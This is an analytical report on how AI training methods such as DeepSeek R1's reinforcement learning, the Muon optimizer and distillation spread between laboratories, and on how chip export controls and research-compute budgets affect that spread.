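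Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced R1's kind of reinforcement learning on a small scale within four days of R1's release. In *TinyZero*, they taught models to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game suits this kind of training because a program can check every answer. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to check and revise its attempts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, a model with 500 million parameters only guessed once and stopped.

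A day later, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) published SimpleRL, which applied a similar recipe to school mathematics. Their model's score on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 questions, rose from five correct answers (16.7%) to ten (33.3%).

By early February, Hugging Face had added GRPO to TRL, its free software library for post-training. A programmer could run the algorithm with about a dozen lines of code, and one had already reproduced the training on a small scale with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Using R1 itself took far more hardware. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* reports that when the company tried to generate training examples with R1, the model fitted on 16 H100s but could handle only eight requests at a time, so the engineers moved to 32 chips.

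DeepSeek had also tried R1-Zero's method on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and scored 47% on the AIME. Hu, Zhang and colleagues started from the same model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) and scored 48.1%. ByteDance and its university partners reached 50% in *DAPO* (2025), eight weeks after R1's release. The Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO teams both published their code and data.

| Date in 2025 | Project | Group | Starting model | Cost or scale | Result |
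|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | TinyZero | Berkeley, US | Qwen2.5-3B | About $30 | Learned Countdown |
| 25 January | SimpleRL | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 problems | 33.3% on AIME 2024 |
| Early February | Open-R1 | Hugging Face, US | Any open model | 32 H100s to generate data | GRPO in a free library |
| February, updated in March | Open-Reasoner-Zero | StepFun and Tsinghua University, China | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 problems | 48.1% on AIME 2024 |
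| 17 March | DAPO | ByteDance and Tsinghua University, China | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems | 50% on AIME 2024 |

Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but the amount of work in a step varies. At each step, their model wrote 64 answers to each of 128 questions, for a total of 9.8 million answers over 1,200 steps. DeepSeek's full-size R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million in 10,400 steps. Nathan Lambert, who reviewed the replications in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, also warns against comparing steps.

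Some of this speed had nothing to do with DeepSeek's paper. Zeng and colleagues had finished many of their experiments before R1 came out and had "independently converged" on a similar approach. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained with a comparably simple method, on the same day as R1. OpenAI's chief research officer said DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those behind o1, OpenAI's own reasoning model. Several groups would probably have developed similar methods within months without the paper. For them, it may have been useful mainly as evidence that the simple approach worked at full scale.

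### What the ByteDance team had to repair

When the ByteDance team ran GRPO as DeepSeek had described it, the model scored only 30. The team then made a series of cumulative changes.

| Change | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30 |
| Ignore answers that the length limit cut off, instead of marking them wrong | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalize answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
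| Weight every token equally, instead of every answer | 42 |
| Replace groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong | 50 |

The second change loosens GRPO's cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The usual cap is 20%, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Unusual steps in an argument therefore stay rare, and the model's answers to a question soon become almost identical. The team raised the cap to 28% and left the limit on decreases unchanged. The largest gain, eight points, came from replacing groups of answers that were all correct or all wrong.

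DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same starting model, so it had evidently solved some of these problems or had better-suited data. The ByteDance team suspected that the R1 paper omitted critical details. If so, the omission delayed competent engineers by a few weeks and affected only those who copied GRPO closely. Hu and colleagues used PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO was meant to simplify, and reached 48.1 without any of ByteDance's fixes to GRPO.

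Lambert thinks that "GRPO is not a special RL algorithm" and that good training questions matter more than small changes to the formula. The ByteDance results count somewhat against him, since the team gained 20 points by changing little except the algorithm. But its starting score of 30 may have been low because of poor settings, so careful tuning might have closed part of the gap. A later project, VAPO, reached 60.4 from the same Qwen model by bringing back the value model that GRPO had removed. Researchers were copying the general idea of rewarding checkable answers, and they could replace the exact algorithm.

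### What "reproduced" usually meant

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys replications of R1. Its overview of reinforcement-learning projects lists 15 models besides DeepSeek's own. Fourteen started from Qwen weights, four of them from versions already trained on R1's outputs. The other, MiMo, is a 7-billion-parameter model that Xiaomi pretrained itself. Only five of the 15 used GRPO under that name, and at least one of them, MiMo, used two of ByteDance's fixes to it.

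These projects reproduced only the last, cheap stage of training. Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining and released the resulting weights. The projects' success shows how quickly a method spreads when suitable weights are also free, but it is much weaker evidence about groups that have the method and no good base model. Many of the American replications depended on Chinese weights, and TinyZero also used verl, a training library from ByteDance.

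None of the surveyed replications matched R1 by repeating its training. They had at most 32 billion parameters, against R1's 671 billion. Skywork-OR1, a 32-billion-parameter model, came within a tenth of a point of R1's AIME score of 79.8. But it started from a model DeepSeek had distilled from R1, which already scored 72.6, so most of its ability came from R1's outputs.

Large companies moved faster. The survey also lists ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 at 86.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 85.7. Both surpassed R1's score within little more than three months of its release. Both companies had their own base models and many chips, and they had probably begun work on reasoning before January. People outside the companies can't tell how much they took from DeepSeek.

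Published work at R1's scale took longer. Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, 18 months after R1 appeared. The team, from Renmin University and the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group, reports results comparable to frontier models' on seven mathematics benchmarks. It says most earlier studies were confined to small models because computing power was limited.

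Ring-Zero also shows how laboratories build on each other's methods. Tang and colleagues took the group comparison from GRPO and a gentler way of capping updates from MiniMax. But the program that wrote the answers and the one that updated the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token, and over long answers these differences grew until training could collapse. The team corrected for them and published the correction, so the next company to train at this scale can use it.

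Groups reproducing DeepSeek's methods also rebuilt some of what it had withheld. By the time of the survey, researchers had released at least 16 sets of questions with checkable answers for reinforcement learning, each with 1,000 to 773,000 examples. Most covered mathematics or programming, so they were much less useful for training a model to write or give legal advice.

### How well the results held up

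In April 2025, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested many of these models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* and found that some of the reported progress was noise. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines which answer a model writes. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One question on the AIME is worth 3.3 points, so a few lucky answers can be mistaken for the effect of a better method. Running the same model on different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points.

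The retest did not reproduce most of the gains reported from further reinforcement learning on R1's smallest distilled model. Developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% for the Open-RS series, but its first version scored 28.9 on the AIME, compared with 28.7 for the unmodified distilled model. Only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0 on the AIME, was clearly better than that model across the benchmarks.

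Reinforcement learning on base models, which is closer to what R1-Zero did, held up better. One project raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3 to 79.4 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. But Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model, which anyone could download, scored 82.9. The 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned model on five of six tests.

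Training on the reasoning of a stronger model gave the most reliable gains. OpenThinker, a Qwen model trained on R1's answers, scored 30.5 on the 2024 AIME, while the model it started from scored 12.3. On the 2025 AIME, which came out too late to be in most training sets, the scores were 26.0 and 7.3. At this size, R1's outputs were more useful to other groups than its training method.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models of up to 7 billion parameters, so their results don't directly undermine the scores of 48.1 and 50 for the 32-billion-parameter models. The teams that reported those scores also averaged 16 and 32 attempts per question, which removes much of the noise from random seeds. But a difference of two points on 30 questions is still too small to show which method is better. Another concern is that the training data may contain test questions. Zhang and colleagues found that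 the makers of only two of the worked-reasoning datasets they surveyed explicitly described how they had removed them.

### How Muon travelled from a hobby contest to DeepSeek-V4

R1's replications took place over a few months and mostly concerned post-training. Muon is a pretraining method with a longer history. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Muon updates each matrix of weights as a whole, whereas AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

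A proposed change to a matrix typically pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in many others. Muon makes these pushes roughly equal, so that training doesn't neglect the weak directions. It does this without computing the directions explicitly. The standard version scales the matrix down and then applies a formula five times that changes the strength s of each direction to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

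A direction that starts with strength 1 ends at about 0.70, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at about 0.71.

Keller Jordan, an independent researcher in the United States, published Muon with six colleagues on 8 December 2024. It came out of a contest to train a small GPT-style model as quickly as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that it improved sample efficiency by over 30%, so a model learns more from the same amount of text. They also used it to train a model as good as the largest GPT-2 for $175.

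Moonshot tested the Muon optimizer at a much larger scale within three months of its release. Moonshot's engineers added weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates in different parts of the model. According to *MuonAll* (2025), they then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens and released the model and checkpoints from the training run. They found Muon about twice as efficient as AdamW, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026).

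Other companies soon adopted Muon too. The blogger varunneal lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 among the large models trained with it. In April 2026, 16 months after Jordan's post, DeepSeek released V4, which uses Muon for most of its parameters and AdamW for the rest. *DeepSeek-V4* gives faster convergence and more stable training as the reasons, but DeepSeek did not quantify the saving.

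Chip controls did not affect any of these steps. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, picked up an American idea within weeks and paid for the large experiment that showed it was worth using. Because Moonshot published its changes, American companies could benefit from that experiment too. Nvidia has since added support for Muon and similar optimizers to Megatron, its software for large training runs. Small projects use Muon too. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) compared the two optimizers on 25 billion tokens before training a family of Portuguese-language models, and chose Muon because training was steadier.

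The size of the saving is less certain than the speed of adoption. A separate paper, also titled *Muon* (2025), supports Moonshot's result: Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with 48 to 52% of the compute. But *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed only 10 to 15% fewer tokens. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, halving the compute equals four to five months of ordinary progress, and a 10 to 15% saving equals about one month.

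Muon's extra arithmetic can also cancel the gain. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW in every trial when both trained on the same data. When both had the same training time instead, AdamW won on language models, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the time. Those models were small, and large companies can spread the extra work over many chips. A laboratory that copies the method without well-written software may still save nothing.

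### Training on R1's outputs

DeepSeek compared copying a method with copying outputs by training Qwen2.5-32B both ways. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 47, while training on R1's answers raised it to 72.6. Smaller models also gained a great deal from R1's answers, as this table of DeepSeek's distilled models shows.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024, reported by DeepSeek | MATH-500, reported by DeepSeek | MATH-500, measured by Hugging Face |
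|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| R1 itself, 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | |

The AIME scores are more informative because even the 7-billion-parameter model scores near the maximum on MATH-500. On AIME, which is harder, the smallest model scores far below R1, while the 32-billion-parameter model gets about nine-tenths of R1's score.

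Other groups quickly repeated this result using R1 as the teacher. Eight days after the release, Willison (2025) quoted an observer's prediction that people would use samples from R1 to turn any other model into a reasoner. Within two weeks, several groups had published collections of R1's answers. Training Qwen2.5-32B on a later collection of 1.4 million examples brought its score to 72.7, level with DeepSeek's own distilled version. Much smaller collections also worked. s1.1, made by training an instruction-tuned Qwen model on 1,000 examples, scored 56.7, more than ByteDance's 50.

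The training itself takes little compute. R1's answers averaged about 6,000 tokens in one of these collections, so 800,000 examples contain 4.8 billion tokens. One pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One chip of the kind assumed earlier would take 640 hours to do this, and less than an hour for 1,000 examples. Several passes would multiply these figures, but they would still be tiny compared with the 2.66 million chip-hours of V3's pretraining.

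This is the cost of adding one skill to a good model, so it doesn't mean that distillation makes frontier training thousands of times cheaper. The student model still relies on knowledge from its pretraining. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the gap between rich and poor laboratories several-fold. That guess is more useful for judging competition between companies, but the R1 results cannot confirm it because they mostly cover mathematics.

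By early February 2025, outlets including the Financial Times were discussing whether DeepSeek had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. A developer's options for dealing with such copying depend on what it has released. Nobody can stop people from distilling R1, because anyone can run the weights on their own machines and read all of the model's reasoning.

A company that offers its model only over the internet has more options. It can limit requests, close suspicious accounts, withhold its best model from most customers, or show answers without the reasoning. The results with 1,000 examples suggest that limiting requests is a weak defence, since an ordinary customer might collect that many answers in a day. Hiding the reasoning probably works better, because these students learned from it. But then honest customers can't check how the model reached its answer either, and a rival can still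 learn something from the answers alone.

### The spread of the weights

Downloading a finished model is even faster. Within two weeks of R1's release, Amazon's cloud service and the American companies Together AI, Fireworks AI and Hyperbolic were offering it to customers, and Dell had announced a version that businesses could run on their own machines.

American businesses have since widely adopted Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that both startups and large companies were adopting them because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models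 later would take years.

Such adoption is evidence that weights spread, not that training methods do. A company that answers customers' questions with Qwen may know nothing about how Alibaba trained it. Counts of downloads and derived models have the same limitation, and they also mix casual experiments with serious use. The 14 replications that started from Qwen weights are a rare example of both kinds of reuse, because their makers used those weights to practise a training method.

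The House chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. The ban would reduce the government's dependence on Chinese developers, but more American open models would give laboratories everywhere, including in China, more base models to apply published methods to.

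## How far efficient methods depend on large compute

Some published methods save little compute in a small training run and a lot in a large one, so a laboratory with few chips gains less from them than a rival with many, even if it copies them quickly. Inventing new methods may also take a lot of compute. In either case, chip controls would hold a laboratory back by more than the size of its largest training run suggests.

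### How a gain can grow with compute

Before the Transformer, researchers mostly built language models as LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the assumed lowest loss any model can reach. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer.

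The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage keeps growing, from about 8-fold at the easy loss target to 29-fold at the harder one. With scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain by 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about 1.9.

The steeper curve favours whoever has more chips. Suppose laboratory A has ten times as much compute as laboratory B. If both train LSTMs, B's loss above the floor is 10^0.067 = 1.17 times A's. If both switch to Transformers, both get better models, but the ratio rises to 10^0.093 = 1.24. The switch therefore widens the performance gap, although B still needs ten times its present compute to close it, the same as before.

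The other scale-dependent gain they identify is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and used this rule to train a model called Chinchilla. The older rule does little harm in a small run, but it makes models increasingly oversized as compute grows. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer rule does not reduce the compute needed at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but reduces it by a factor of 1.8 at 10²¹ and a factor of 7 at 10²³.

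Scale dependence helps chip controls less than it might seem, because 10²³ FLOP is not much compute for a restricted company. It takes about 70,000 chip-hours, which cost $140,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek used about 33 times as much compute to train V3, so it gets a great deal of the newer rule's benefit, most of which a student with one chip misses.

### Accounting for a decade of progress

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain the standard estimate that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They swapped modern components of a small Transformer for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The separate gains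 multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

The researchers took figures for other improvements from earlier research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and up to 3 for better data. These bring the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

In their account, most of the remaining gain appears only in larger runs. They extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023.

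| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

Gundlach and colleagues compare the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the logarithm of the total gain. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of better methods may have given only a 20-fold gain. Ten years of cheaper hardware gave a gain of about 32-fold, so small developers may have gained more from chips than from methods.

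The total is very uncertain. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the figures for 2023 require a 65,000-fold extrapolation. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can bring the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also tuned large LSTMs much less than large Transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than this one. The 22,000-fold estimate may also be about ten times too high, according to a critique that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

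The claim that most of the gain depends on scale is better supported, because it held in every variation tested. But both scale-dependent changes are old, and every serious laboratory already uses them. Adding the later components tested, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding a token's position, barely changed the exponent, from 0.089 to 0.093. The study is therefore better evidence of why large developers gained so much up to 2023 than of who would gain from a method published today.

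### Where DeepSeek's methods fall

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* sorts methods into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until the model is large. The paper's Chicago team tested this by training small GPT-2-style models of two sizes. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Sorted as | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
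|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart tokens are | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, which keeps internal values in a steady range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, in which all heads share keys and values | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which reads only some earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

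The combined gain of 3.5 is the study's main evidence that a laboratory with few chips can still make progress. But the gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If it did not depend on compute, it should have held steady. The team tested only two sizes, so it is unclear whether the gain would level off or keep shrinking. They also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although full training takes about 600,000, so some methods may only have sped up the early part of training.

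The reported gains for the compute-dependent methods are also inconsistent with their losses. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), so by the study's definition its gain should be above 1, not 0.96. The same is true of multi-query attention, by a smaller margin. Correcting these gains would strengthen the case that the methods improve with scale, but the inconsistency is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

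The classification is least certain for the mixture-of-experts design, which accounts for most of V3's saving over Llama. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls it compute-dependent and credits it with a 7- to 11-fold gain. The 11 comes from comparing V3 with Llama, which is confounded by other differences between the models. The 7 comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as a dense model that used the same compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2-fold gain. Neither study trained its own mixture-of-experts model. An earlier 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from DeepSeek matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold gain.

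DeepSeek's other techniques are harder still to place, because neither study tested them.

| Technique | Evidence about scale | Probable dependence on large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Estimates from 2 to 11, with no test across sizes | Disputed |
| Latent attention | Shrinks the cache, as multi-query attention does | Saves most in large models with long texts |
| 8-bit training | Little loss of quality at 16 and about 230 billion parameters | Small, if the chips support 8-bit arithmetic |
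| DualPipe | Hides the time that chips spend exchanging data | Useful only on a large cluster |
| GRPO | Programmers have used it on models with 1 billion parameters | Small |

Some of these methods need many chips to hold the model in memory, however few operations they perform. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, so storing them takes nine 80-gigabyte chips, and training needs much more memory than that. A university group might have enough processing power for a small training run of such a model but too little memory to hold it.

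DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips, so all of these methods work at that scale. Their need for compute therefore mostly puts groups with a few dozen chips at a disadvantage to laboratories with thousands. It is unknown whether a company with 200,000 chips gains proportionally more from them, which would matter more for the contest between American and Chinese laboratories.

### Improving methods on a fixed number of chips

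Scale dependence also affects how fast a laboratory under chip controls can improve. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves without more chips. His reasoning applies equally to a laboratory that can't buy more.

A laboratory whose compute is capped may gain less from new training methods than a company whose compute is growing. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and, using new methods, 3 × 10²⁵ the next. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, the company would measure a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. But part of that gain may exist only because the run was larger. If the company had used the new methods with 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones might have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. A laboratory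 limited to 10²⁵ FLOP gets the smaller gain. Over three such years, its efficiency would improve about 16-fold, while the growing company would measure a 37-fold improvement.

These numbers are invented, and Davidson expects the real difference to be small, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in between. Still, the yearly rates researchers quote come mostly from periods when training runs were growing quickly. A laboratory whose compute has stopped growing should probably expect a somewhat lower rate, so it may take longer to catch up than estimated.

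### How much compute it takes to invent a method

If new methods took enormous experiments to discover, chip controls would slow a rival's research as well as its training. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined this using 36 pretraining innovations from Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. Where the original paper for an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett calculated the total number of operations in all the reported experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

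| Innovation | Time needed on one chip of the kind assumed earlier | Speed of the original hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, an optimizer | 12 hours | Not stated |
| Transformer | 28 hours | 0.1 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalization | 4 days | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 18 days | 2.5 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips | Negligible | 50 |

A method that needs large compute to show its full value can take very little compute to invent. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer produced most of a decade's progress, yet all the training in the original paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one modern chip could perform in about a day.

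A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so the inventors knew the results would be identical and didn't have to train a whole model to check. They still needed enough chips to test the speed, as with ZeRO.

Barnett found that only about half of the innovations would have been ruled out by either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. These estimates may overstate the effect, because researchers under a cap could run their chips for longer or design experiments that need less compute. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

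The compute needed to develop these methods is rising, however. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. Hardware performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek could still manage that, because a cluster the size of the one used for V3 can run roughly two dozen projects of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year if it does nothing else, but a university usually couldn't run even one.

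### The experiments that papers leave out

The main objection to Barnett's estimate is that he could count only the experiments that successful papers report. If a laboratory tests twenty ideas with similar amounts of compute and one works, the paper covers about a twentieth of the compute used. The figures also leave out the earlier research that an invention builds on. Barnett acknowledges both gaps and calls his totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used. But the inventions could have required less than these totals, since researchers with fewer chips would have used compute more carefully.

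Many original papers also lack a large-scale test, which somebody has to pay for before a company will risk an expensive training run. Muon came out of a small contest, and only Moonshot's much larger experiment showed that it was worth adopting. Small experiments can also mislead. Later researchers traced the mistake in Kaplan's 2020 rule partly to the small models it was based on. In the Chicago experiments, sparse attention looked harmful at 50 million parameters but roughly neutral or better at 110 million, so a laboratory that could afford only the smaller test might have dropped the idea.

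Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on research compute in 2024. The rest went to this hidden work, including scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch took OpenAI's total compute spending from press reports and estimated the training costs separately. It counted trial runs made in preparation for a final run as experiments, which seems right for this purpose.

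Epoch AI found the same pattern at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, despite their much smaller budgets, using figures the two companies disclosed as they prepared to go public. Research spending can also grow while final training runs shrink. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final run than in GPT-4.5's, while its annual spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

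These budgets are consistent with Barnett's count. Testing a single successful idea can take little compute even when finding it takes a lot, because nobody knows beforehand which ideas will work. But his count doesn't show that a laboratory with few chips will make discoveries as often as one with many.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how often. Researchers think of ideas and compute tests them, so each is of little use without the other. In the version he adopts,

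rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same staff and a tenth of the compute, a laboratory progresses 10^(−0.45) = 0.35 times as fast. It would need 6.6 times as much research labour to make up for the missing compute. The exponents are assumed, not measured, and the formula may overstate the progress of a laboratory with less compute, because once its chips are always busy, adding researchers no longer helps.

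Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributed about 80% of the company's acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Once he accounts for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He takes this as an argument for rules that restrict research compute. It also suggests that a rival under chip controls can't get the same acceleration just by giving its researchers equally good AI assistants.

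### When the best methods are secret

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have taken more.

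A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million on the chip assumed earlier, at $2 an hour. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times as much. Much of that may go to answering customers' requests, but one run of this size would still be a small part of that spending.

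*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. On this account, Anthropic's chip advantage leads mainly to better methods and data, and only partly to larger models.

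Outsiders can't check how much each method contributed to the progress, but Kaplan's figures show that much of it came after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's combined capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 149. Gundlach and colleagues, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* and Barnett all studied pretraining, so they leave open whether reinforcement learning methods depend on scale. Ring-Zero's training problems suggest that some difficulties appear only in very large models, but GRPO's success in small ones suggests that reinforcement learning methods may not depend on scale.

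A restricted company may have enough chips for the final run. Doing 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would take about 32,000 chips of the kind assumed earlier. That is far more than the cluster that trained V3 had, but a large Chinese technology company might be able to get that many. It would still lack Anthropic's methods and data. If it had to find them through its own experiments, a shortage of chips for research would slow it down even if it had enough for the final run.

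Publishing the methods would remove much of that handicap. If final runs take a tenth of a leader's research compute, a rival that could copy everything else perfectly could produce the same model with that tenth. In principle, full disclosure could therefore offset a tenfold disadvantage in research compute, at least for one generation of models. Actual disclosures are far less complete, as MiniMax's and Zhipu AI's spending on experiments suggests. Chip controls and secrecy reinforce each other, because the controls make it more expensive to rediscover what the leaders hide.

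Secrecy also biases the evidence, because Barnett could study only methods that Meta and DeepSeek had described. The methods that leading companies withhold may need far more compute to invent or use, since those companies have so much of it. Or they may be simple tricks that anyone could copy, which companies have the most reason to hide. Anthropic's explanation that its redacted evidence could accelerate other developers fits both possibilities, because those developers include OpenAI and Google as well as laboratories with few chips. METR reports that much of this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain, so seeing it might not settle the question. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which should make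 it easier to judge how much compute its research uses without revealing the methods.

For now, laboratories with limited compute, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, write many of the most detailed public accounts of large-scale training. They can publish only methods that they have made work on the chips they have, so the published methods are probably better suited to a cluster of a few thousand chips than the ones OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep private.

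## How quickly chip limits bite, and where they leak

Four years after the first US controls, Chinese laboratories still train models that come close to the best American ones. An export ban only stops new deliveries. Companies keep the chips they already own, and Chinese companies have also found other ways to get compute. The quality of their models therefore isn't proof that the controls don't work, though critics often treat it that way.

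### Why controls act slowly

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that bought chips for years before the controls began. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both, said the fund went from one graphics chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The fund also spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips.

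A stockpile like this loses its value gradually, as competitors buy more chips. Suppose two companies own the same number of chips when a ban begins. One never gets another chip, and the other doubles its compute every year. The restricted company has half its rival's compute after one year and an eighth after three. If both know the same methods and training efficiency rises sixfold a year, the restricted company is less than five months behind after the first year, when the ban would seem to have had little effect, and nearly 14 months behind after the third.

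Frontier training runs also keep growing. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and by 2030 a frontier run could take millions, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. A company that still had only 25,000 of the same chips would have about 1% of what it needed for a run of 2.5 million.

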